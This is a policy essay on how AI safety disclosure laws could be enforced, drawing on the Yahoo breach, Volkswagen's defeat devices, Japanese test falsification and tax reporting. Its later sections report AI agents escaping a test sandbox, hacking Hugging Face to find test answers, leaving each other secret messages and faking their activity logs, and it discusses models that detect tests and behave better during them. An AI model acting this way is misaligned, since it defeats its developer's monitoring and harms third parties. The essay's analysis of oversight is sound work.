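Yahoo is the best-known example. In late 2014, its security staff learned within days of a break-in that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, including email addresses, birth dates and encrypted passwords. The company didn't tell investors until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Until then, its filings warned of the risk of data breaches without mentioning that one had happened. Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million, and in 2018 the SEC fined Yahoo's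 successor company $35 million.

The SEC brought four similar cases in 2024, against Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast. Hackers had reached all four through widely used software from SolarWinds. According to the SEC, Unisys described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. Unisys paid $4 million and the others about $1 million each. The agency found these cases by investigating companies that the SolarWinds hack might have affected. California has no similar list of frontier developers that might have something to report.

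A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 gives a listed company four business days to disclose a cyberattack after determining that the attack is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the four days don't start until it does. The start of New York's 72-hour limit for reporting AI incidents is harder to delay, because it can come before the company reaches a conclusion.

The state laws are weaker than the SEC's rule on which incidents must be reported. Neither law requires a developer to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody. If the developer were a listed company, the theft could easily be material to shareholders, and the SEC's rule would then require a public announcement. An investor who reads about a suspicious outage can check whether the company has disclosed an attack, but an outsider who suspects an AI incident can't check whether the developer has reported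 it, because the reports are confidential.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out

Neither state law requires a named officer to certify the frontier AI framework, the transparency report or the risk summaries. The penalties fall on the company, so an executive who approves a false safety claim does not risk prison under these laws, whereas the executive of a listed company does for false accounts. Certification would be easy to add and would work best for factual statements, such as that the company ran every test its framework promised. It would give the public little additional protection against vague or optimistic judgments about catastrophic risk, because an executive could honestly certify them.

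Neither law requires an auditor to check the statements or offers whistleblowers a cash award. California's protections may stop a developer from punishing certain employees who speak out, but they don't compensate someone who then leaves the industry. Copying the SEC's percentages would not help much, because the fines are too small. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and California's maximum for one violation is exactly $1 million. Even at the SEC's top rate of 30 percent, the award would be $300,000, which is modest for a well-paid engineer risking a career.

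The hardest part of securities enforcement to copy in AI laws is the shareholder who loses money. When a company's accounts turn out to be false, its share price usually falls, which gives investors and their lawyers a financial reason to find out why and sue. A false statement about catastrophic risk may harm nobody for years, and the eventual victims may have no connection to the company. Until someone is harmed, no one has a loss to recover, and investors may even benefit if the developer saves money on safety.

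Like securities law, the two AI laws ban misleading statements and rely on officials who mainly read what they receive. California's law also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel similar to the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. The AI laws share a weakness with securities law too, which Yahoo's filings illustrate. A general warning about a risk can sound candid while omitting that the event has already happened.

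Securities law can also apply directly to AI safety claims. Alphabet and Meta are listed companies, so if either misled investors by publishing a false account of its safety practices, shareholders could sue and the SEC could investigate. An employee who exposed the falsehood might qualify for an SEC award that neither state offers. But the employee would have to show that the statement mattered to investors, who might not care about a safety failure that costs the company nothing.

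## Whether a firm's own tests can be trusted: vehicle emissions

An auditor can check a company's accounts against its invoices and bank records, but often the only way to check a test result is to run the test again. Large frontier developers must publish the results of their own catastrophic risk assessments, and carmakers have been sending regulators their own emissions results for decades. The carmakers' record includes a famous fraud and a lot of gaming that probably broke no rules. Japan's government told 85 companies to search their own test records for misconduct and published their findings.

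### How a car gets its emissions certificate

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the United States until the EPA issues a *certificate of conformity*. The company applies for a separate certificate for each model year and each group of similar vehicles. An authorized representative signs the application, which must include the results of tests the company ran under the Federal Test Procedures. In these tests, a car runs through a sequence of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, while instruments analyze its exhaust. Every company uses the same sequence, called a drive cycle, and because it is public, anyone with the equipment can repeat the test. The EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues separate approvals for cars sold in that state.

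Repeating a laboratory test can expose a company that invented its figures, but not a car that behaves differently on the road. To detect such cars, the EPA relied on the company to describe its own design. The application must list and justify every feature that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions it senses, such as temperature or speed. Some adjustments are legitimate because they protect the engine from damage. A feature that weakens the controls in ordinary driving without such a reason is a *defeat device*, and the EPA won't certify a car that has one.

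Volkswagen's applications for emissions certificates included a signed assurance that the company had tested its vehicles "in accordance with good engineering practice". Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice that its employees had obtained the certificates by deception.

### Software that recognized the test

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, were about to apply in full. Supervisors realized that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. Their subordinates wrote software that recognized the driving pattern used in official tests. During a test, the car ran its emission controls properly and passed. On the road, it reduced them substantially, and NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit.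 The EPA couldn't detect this by repeating the tests, because the software recognized them in the agency's lab just as it did in Volkswagen's.

The engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 one of the engineers warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not go into the American cars in that form. Others objected that autumn. In November the supervisor in charge of engine development heard an explanation of the software, decided to continue, and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

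Audi used a similar trick in cars with larger engines. These cars reduced NOx by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust, but injected less of it in normal driving than in tests. That allowed longer intervals between services and a smaller tank, which left more trunk space.

The software malfunctioned in 2012. Parts of the exhaust system were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which the hardware couldn't withstand for long. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used in the explanation. The engineers then made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test. They improved the detection by checking whether the steering wheel was being turned, since it isn't turned during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version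 in cars already on the road during routine maintenance, and employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

The deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015 and covered about 585,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche vehicles. Many people inside the company knew, and several raised objections with supervisors, some of whom had approved the software. No employee told American regulators until August 2015. California's whistleblower protections for some AI staff address this problem.

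### A road test that was supposed to show diesel was clean

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. American limits were tighter, so it wanted to test diesel cars sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and received about $69,387.

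The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW in the spring of 2013. It had planned to work near its campus and in Florida, but moved to southern California, where it could find suitable cars. The move gave it access to CARB's laboratory, where it ran the two Volkswagens through the official cycle. The team also drove the cars on five routes through cities, on highways and in the hills, using a portable emissions measurement system that it had checked against the laboratory's instruments.

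Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported the results without naming the makers:

| Car | NOx in the laboratory (limit about 0.044 g/km) | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except in the hills, where it was about 10 times the limit |

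By these figures, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, and the Passat roughly 14 to 55 times as much. Cold engines normally pollute more, but they could not have caused the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines while the laboratory cycle included a cold start.

The road figures alone didn't prove that anyone had cheated. The BMW also exceeded the limit on steep climbs, and Thompson and colleagues cautioned against drawing conclusions about diesel cars in general from three cars that differed in technology or manufacturer. A regulator still had to ask Volkswagen why its cars polluted so much less on a treadmill than on the road.

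### Seventeen months of false explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April the task force briefed a supervisor on the per-vehicle fines the company could face if the regulators found out.

CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of its own. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap. The company offered software and hardware fixes, and in December it announced a voluntary recall. Audi employees also misled CARB. In March 2015 they assured it that the larger engines didn't have the same problem, and CARB approved that year's new models the next day.

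The regulators made progress when they threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with CARB. The next day an employee disregarded the instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA published its notice of violation on September 18. In November, after a second notice about the larger engines, the company still denied having installed forbidden software in them. Less than three weeks later, Audi representatives admitted that those engines did contain such software.

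In the days before the September admission, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had. Several understood this as advice to delete documents. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands, many of which the company later recovered.

CARB and the EPA had an advantage over the state officials who will enforce the AI laws. Volkswagen could not sell its 2016 cars without their approval, so it lost money every week that it left their questions unanswered. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to get approval for a model, so a developer that gives evasive answers can keep selling it while the attorney general decides whether to sue.

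### What Volkswagen and its staff paid

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and accepted an independent monitor for up to three years. It had already agreed to spend about $11 billion compensating customers and funding projects to reduce NOx. The total was about $15.3 billion, or roughly $26,000 per car.

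The criminal fine could have been much larger. Prosecutors estimated the loss from the offense at $8.5 billion, after halving their initial figure because both sides would have faced risks in a contested hearing. Federal sentencing guidelines called for a fine of two to four times that loss, or about $17 billion to $34 billion. Prosecutors then took roughly 20 percent off the bottom of the range for cooperation and subtracted the $11 billion Volkswagen was already paying, which left a figure close to the actual fine.

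The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* also announced charges against six executives and employees. Most of them stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. American courts sent two people to prison in 2017, the engineer James Liang for 40 months and the manager Oliver Schmidt for seven years. The German convictions came eight to ten years after the company confessed. Audi's former chief executive Rupert Stadler received a suspended sentence in 2023. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers in May 2025 and gave two of them prison terms. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until the scandal broke, opened in 2024, but the court suspended it because of his health.

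### Regulators had seen defeat devices before

The EPA had already sued Volkswagen once over defeat devices, in a case about four of its 1973 models that the company settled for $120,000 in 1974, as Carder and colleagues note. In 1995 General Motors agreed to spend about $45 million over Cadillacs whose engine computers let pollution rise when the air conditioning was on. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled for more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in fines, over engines that switched to a dirtier, fuel-saving mode at highway speeds.

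Truck-engine makers later had to measure emissions on the road as well. Regulators did not extend the requirement to passenger cars, although the truck case had shown that an engine's computer could tell highway driving from a laboratory test. After the Volkswagen scandal, Carder and colleagues included on-road testing of cars, as was already done for trucks, in a list of possible reforms.

Other manufacturers' vehicles had similar gaps between road and laboratory results. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, found that 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the NOx standard in urban and rural driving, and that Ram 1500 pickups reached about 25 times the standard on highways. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary, which made both vehicles, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022 and agreed to pay about $300 million.

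The practice appears to have been common in Europe. A later ICCT white paper covered about 1,400 tests that government authorities had run under controlled conditions. Emissions exceeded a threshold that the ICCT considers suspicious in 85 percent of tests on diesel cars certified to the Euro 5 standard, and in 77 percent of tests on early cars certified to the stricter Euro 6 standard. In 40 to 75 percent of tests and vehicle averages, emissions were "extreme", which the ICCT takes as near-certain evidence of a prohibited defeat device. The ICCT set these thresholds itself, and no court has applied them. European manufacturers have argued that their software protects the engine, a purpose that the law allows in some circumstances.

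### The fuel figures that drifted away from the road

A defeat device is an extreme way to pass a test. European carmakers showed that a whole industry can shift an official figure substantially by less drastic means.

Until 2007 no European rule depended directly on a car's fuel consumption rating. The EU then announced limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, made them law in 2009 and began enforcing them in 2012. Emissions rise in proportion to the fuel a car burns, so the laboratory fuel rating now determined whether a company paid a fine. If manufacturers had left their fleets unchanged, the fines would have averaged €1,250 per vehicle. Several countries also began taxing cars according to the same rating.

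*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares cars' fuel consumption ratings with the fuel that drivers actually bought. The data came from a Dutch company whose payment cards log fuel purchases and odometer readings, and included 24 million transactions by about 266,000 drivers after unreliable entries were removed. In the late 1990s, cars used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than their ratings indicated. For models released in 2014, the gap was almost 55 percent. Average rated consumption had fallen from 6.2 liters per 100 kilometers in 2006 to less than 4, while actual consumption fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee concluded that about 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

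Most drivers in the sample had company cars, and their employers paid for the fuel, so they may drive less economically than other people. That could explain why a gap existed but not why it grew, unless their habits changed sharply just as the rules did. The gap also grew after Reynaert and Sallee accounted for the model, the season, the distance driven and the age of the car. Their evidence that the policy caused the growth rests mainly on timing, because the EU announced the limits years in advance and applied them to every manufacturer.

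Much of the gaming was probably lawful. Outside laboratories ran the European test, but the carmakers paid them, and the rules didn't expressly forbid manufacturers from submitting modified cars. Companies removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over bodywork seams, took off side mirrors and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to be efficient at exactly the test speeds. Reynaert and Sallee didn't measure how much each technique contributed, so some of the gap may have come from illegal software.

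The gap between test results and on-road performance grew substantially for all ten major brands compared, and Renault, Toyota and Ford had the largest gaps. If a few cheats had been responsible, the spread between car models would have widened, but it did not. Competition may help explain why the increase was so widespread. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a company that gamed the tests while all its rivals were honest gained roughly three times as much with regulation as without it.

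Car buyers gained overall in the same simulations, because gaming made the rules cheaper to meet and the resulting lower prices outweighed the harm from misleading labels. The cost fell on everyone exposed to climate change, and Reynaert and Sallee put it at $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014. If an AI developer's risk assessments were similarly generous, its customers might also pay less and have little reason to complain.

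### Japan asks a whole industry to check itself

Evidence from Japan gives a rough idea of how many other companies falsify their tests, which the Volkswagen case does not show. Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) approves each type of vehicle based on safety and emissions tests, many of which manufacturers run themselves.

In December 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, reported the findings of an outside committee it had appointed. According to MLIT's notice about the report, *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), the committee found misconduct in the type-approval applications for all 28 models Daihatsu was making or developing, and for 18 discontinued ones. It counted 142 new cases, including irregularities in frontal crash tests and false entries in brake test reports. DW's *Is Japan's car-testing scandal the new Dieselgate?* traces the manipulation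 back to the late 1980s.

Daihatsu then checked the affected vehicles and confirmed that they met the standard in 141 of 142 cases. By April 2024 the ministry had verified that every model in production complied. Most of the false reports therefore described cars that would have passed an honest test, but the company had sold them for decades without proper evidence of that.

In January 2024 the ministry ordered 85 other manufacturers and importers of vehicles and parts to look for misconduct in their own applications over the previous decade. It defined misconduct as deliberately altering a test vehicle, making false entries or tampering with data. Mazda's *Investigation report on applications for type designation* covered 2,403 tests.

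MLIT's *型式指定申請における不正行為の有無等に関する調査報告結果について* (2024) gives a final count of 80 companies without misconduct and five with it: Mazda, Yamaha, Honda, Suzuki and Toyota. All five were among the 13 domestic vehicle manufacturers on the ministry's list, so the rate was 38 percent in that group and 6 percent overall. None of the 10 vehicle importers reported any misconduct, and neither did any of the makers and importers of parts and other equipment. Importers may know less about tests that their parent companies ran abroad.

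These rates measure the misconduct that companies admitted. The ministry checked some of the admissions by sending inspectors to the five companies in June. They found nothing new at Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki, according to MLIT's *自動車メーカー４社の不正行為に関する国土交通省の対応等について* (2024). Toyota had admitted to misconduct involving seven models and reported in early July that it had found no more. The inspectors found misconduct involving seven more models, four of them still in production, and concluded that Toyota had misreported the facts about two of the original seven. MLIT's *トヨタ自動車（株）の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024) records these findings and the corrective order that followed.

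Toyota searched under a direct government order and intense publicity but missed half the affected models, a shortfall similar to that in Norway's self-audits. It may have overlooked the cases or interpreted "misconduct" more narrowly than the inspectors did. The ministry's inspections announced that summer were of companies that had already confessed, so the 80 clean reports rest mainly on the companies' own word. The list also shows no misconduct at Hino, a truck maker that had admitted in 2022 to falsifying engine data, presumably because the ministry was counting only new discoveries.

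An earlier round of self-reporting was even less reassuring. The ministry had asked 23 companies a different, narrower question: whether they had counted failed emissions or fuel tests as valid. Suzuki, Mazda and Yamaha said yes, and all three confessed again in 2024. Toyota, Honda and Daihatsu reported nothing improper, and the ministry noted that it had not verified the answers. Those three may have answered truthfully, but a regulator that had used the replies to decide whom to inspect would have passed over Daihatsu.

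### Road tests, surprise tests and checks on used cars

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices as part of its routine oversight, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Screening can include driving conditions outside the published cycle, so that software written to recognize the cycle isn't triggered. Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" cycles, or cycles that regulators refresh periodically, and testing across a wider range of temperatures and altitudes.

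Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already adding road tests to the approval process (ICCT 2014). Since September 2017 new types of car in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment, and a longer laboratory test has replaced the one that companies had learned to exploit. Since 2020 national authorities have also had to test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

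Road tests and checks on cars already in use both make regulators less dependent on a manufacturer's candor. Road tests are harder for a car's software to detect, and in-use checks catch cars that differ from the approved prototype.

Japan's reforms put more weight on the companies. *国土交通省「自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会」のとりまとめの概要と今後の対応* (三宅 and 大西, 2025) summarizes the proposals a ministry panel published in December 2024, which combine stronger internal controls at manufacturers with closer state monitoring and more effective rules. Japan had also revised its system after earlier scandals. Fortune (2024) mentions more than a decade of scandals, including falsified emissions and fuel economy data, at companies such as Nissan, Mazda and Suzuki.

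### A fixed public test and a test of the developer's choosing

Volkswagen needed secret software because regulators had set both the emissions limit and the test, and its cars couldn't pass without it. An AI developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, so if a model's results are alarming, the developer can openly loosen a threshold or switch to a different test instead of falsifying anything.

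The European fuel test is therefore a closer precedent for AI than the defeat device. The nearest equivalent to taping over a car's seams would be giving testers little time, or stopping after a few failed attempts to get dangerous help from a model. A developer could also test a version that refuses dangerous requests and make little effort to get around the refusals. Even if its transparency report described each choice accurately, the test results would still understate what a determined user could achieve.

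The fixed limit also helped outsiders expose Volkswagen. The West Virginia team could state its results as multiples of a legal standard, and CARB could ask why the same car had passed in the laboratory. A researcher who gets a worrying result from an AI model has no official limit to compare it with. The developer can answer that its own assessment measured something else, and critics already dispute how some developers read their own frameworks. That answer would be harder to give if developers published their test methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, but neither law explicitly requires that much detail.

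Outsiders also have less access to AI models than to cars. The West Virginia researchers needed three cars, portable instruments and less than $70,000. Anyone can query a released model, but usually through the developer's servers, where the company can see the questions and may recognize a tester.

A car can detect an emissions test only if somebody programs it to, but an AI model might learn to tell a test from ordinary use, and behave better during the test, without the developer intending it. The developer could then report its results in good faith and still be wrong. In the car industry, the remedy for products that detect tests is unannounced testing under realistic conditions, but neither state law gives officials a right to run such tests on an unreleased model.

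## Who could catch a false report by an AI developer

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen because they could test its cars on the road with their own instruments. Employees, journalists and industry regulators expose corporate fraud more often than the SEC does. These people all had evidence that the company did not control. A frontier AI developer keeps most of the evidence about its models on its own or rented computers, so the chance of catching a false statement depends on who else has a record of the same fact and whether anyone can make the developer open its own records.

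### Income that someone else also reports

The clearest figures on the value of a second record come from income tax. American employers send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a record of what they paid each worker, and banks do the same for interest. This *third-party reporting* lets the IRS check what taxpayers report about their own income. Nobody sends the IRS a record of what households pay a self-employed plumber in cash.

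For tax years 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated how much income people misreported, as a share of the amount they should have reported:

| Type of income | What the IRS receives from others | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | Employers report it and withhold tax | 1% |
| Interest, dividends and pensions | Payers report it | 6% |
| Capital gains and partnership income | Others report part of it | 15% |
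| Sole proprietors' profits and rents | Little or nothing | 55% |

Some of the difference may come from the taxpayers rather than the records. Business owners may view tax differently than employees do, and they can exaggerate expenses as well as hide income. The IRS also has to estimate what its auditors miss, which is hardest where no second record exists.

The economist Henrik Kleven and four colleagues published similar evidence in 2011 from a field experiment in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties reported and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Audits and warning letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, presumably because people were already declaring almost all of it.

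The second record works because whoever makes it has little reason to join in the lie. An employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so a worker can hide part of a salary only if the employer is willing to give up part of that deduction.

### What cloud companies and chip sellers could confirm

Training compute could have a second record of this kind. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which log each customer's use to bill for it. Chipmakers and their distributors know how many chips they sold and to whom. A state could require cloud companies to name any customer that used enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, then check whether that customer is on New York's list of registered developers.

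Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anything of cloud companies or chip sellers. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers' large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

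A cloud company would be a less independent witness than an employer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google trains its models on chips it designed, in its own data centers, so there may be no outside party to ask. xAI, which develops the Grok models, also built its own data center, but it bought the chips from Nvidia, so Nvidia has invoices for them.

A cloud company's billing records would show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not how many operations the chips performed. Suppose a customer used 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the total would be 50,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3.9 × 10^26 operations. Chips don't reach full speed in training, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 30 percent of full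 speed, the total is about 1.2 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold. At 25 percent, it is about 0.97 × 10^26, below the threshold. The cloud company may not know that percentage, though the customer can measure it.

Many chips perform twice as many operations a second when they use less precise numbers, and both laws count every operation alike, so the same chip time could produce twice the count. The records also may not show whether the customer spent the 90 days training one model, training five, or answering users' questions. They would be good evidence that a company had the means to cross the threshold and should explain itself, but poor evidence that it had done so.

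### How far outside estimates disagree

Researchers without billing records can instead estimate the computation used in training from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, and about 1.2 × 10^26 to train on 20 trillion.

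The leading American developers seldom publish either number. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and outsiders have to guess the fraction. Reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, because the model generates many attempts at a problem, often long ones, before training adjusts it, and outsiders don't know how many.

The resulting disagreements are large. An article from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that no current model passes 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power used to train AI models, has estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Brookings statement may rest on older figures, since the largest training runs have grown quickly. But a legislator who relied on it would think that the two state laws covered only companies partway through a bigger run, even though Epoch's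 estimate puts Grok 4 at about five times the threshold.

The uncertainty makes little difference for the best-known developers. OpenAI, for example, says it complies with SB 53 rather than claiming the law doesn't cover it. The uncertainty matters when a company claims to have stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, because no outside estimate is precise enough to disprove the claim. Revenue, which also determines coverage, is much easier to check because tax authorities, accountants and investors see it too.

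### A watchdog compares a model with the company's own rules

After a developer publishes its framework, anyone can compare it with what the company does. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, did so less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect.

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The framework calls for special safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI broke a commitment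 that SB 53 now makes binding.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

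The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that a company should clarify its own unclear rules before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

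Compulsory publication let the Midas Project raise this complaint without inside information. But settling it requires an authoritative reading of a rule the company wrote and a measurement of autonomy that doesn't depend on the company's own proxies, and the public has neither. The episode also gives developers a reason to write looser frameworks, because the Midas Project would have had no specific commitment to compare with the company's conduct if the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards" for risky models.

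### The victim notices first

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause on July 21. According to the state, the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

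Hugging Face played the role here that an employer plays in income tax, because it kept its own records of what happened in its systems, for its own protection. But a victim can notice only what reaches it. No outsider would have seen another breach that California alleges, in which OpenAI's agents compromised OpenAI's own internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

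Outside researchers learned more, but only because OpenAI gave them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, published a report in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they agreed to study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed or how well it responded. Calvin said it was an "open question" what the company knew and when. That would also be the central question in any case about a late report, because California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident.

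Nor could a university team have run its own test, as with Volkswagen's cars, because one of the models involved was unreleased.

Employees could have spoken up. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower AI development, which shows that many are willing to criticize the industry in public. But signing a letter about the industry's direction is a much smaller step than telling the attorney general that their own employer's statement is false.

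### Why the break-in appears to fall outside the reporting duty

OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California about the break-in. The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident identically, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the event arguably falls outside that definition.

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but nobody was hurt, and the known losses at Hugging Face fell far short of a catastrophe as the laws define it.

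That leaves deception by a model, which has several conditions, all of which an event must meet.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this had happened. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might have just been using every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evidence is stronger now because, according to Mission Local's account of the METR report, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that a developer uses for monitoring is hard to call anything but deception, whatever one thinks about an AI model's intentions.

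The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This condition is probably met. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks, and Arnold and Llerena argue that it was not designed to elicit deception, let alone an attack on a real company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the clause is narrower than that.

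Finally, the deception must have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases what it could do in theory, and a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass injury. But both laws list a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could come about, and the agents did both. The clause requires evidence of higher risk, not the catastrophe itself, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

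California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in its Homeland Security Division, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

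Under the state's interpretation of SB 53, OpenAI could lawfully have kept silent. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to a previously undisclosed attack on a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those events either. Every developer could therefore have accurately filed every incident report the law requires, and the state would still not have learned of any of these events.

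A duty to report might not have revealed much anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that the laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. To judge this incident, they write, officials would need to know, among other things, how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach lasted before OpenAI noticed, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They would base the duty on how much the government could learn about risk from a report, so that it covered unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone was hurt. They would also give agencies the power to investigate.

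They also warn that a company has an incentive to avoid reports by testing less if it has to report only what its risk assessments uncover and the law sets no minimum for those assessments.

### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, meaning model behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

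The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in and does not require injury or a billion dollars in damage, which would be a substantial improvement. But it is limited to third parties, so it would exclude agents that took over only the developer's own systems, as California alleges some of OpenAI's did. Outsiders are least likely to notice those incidents.

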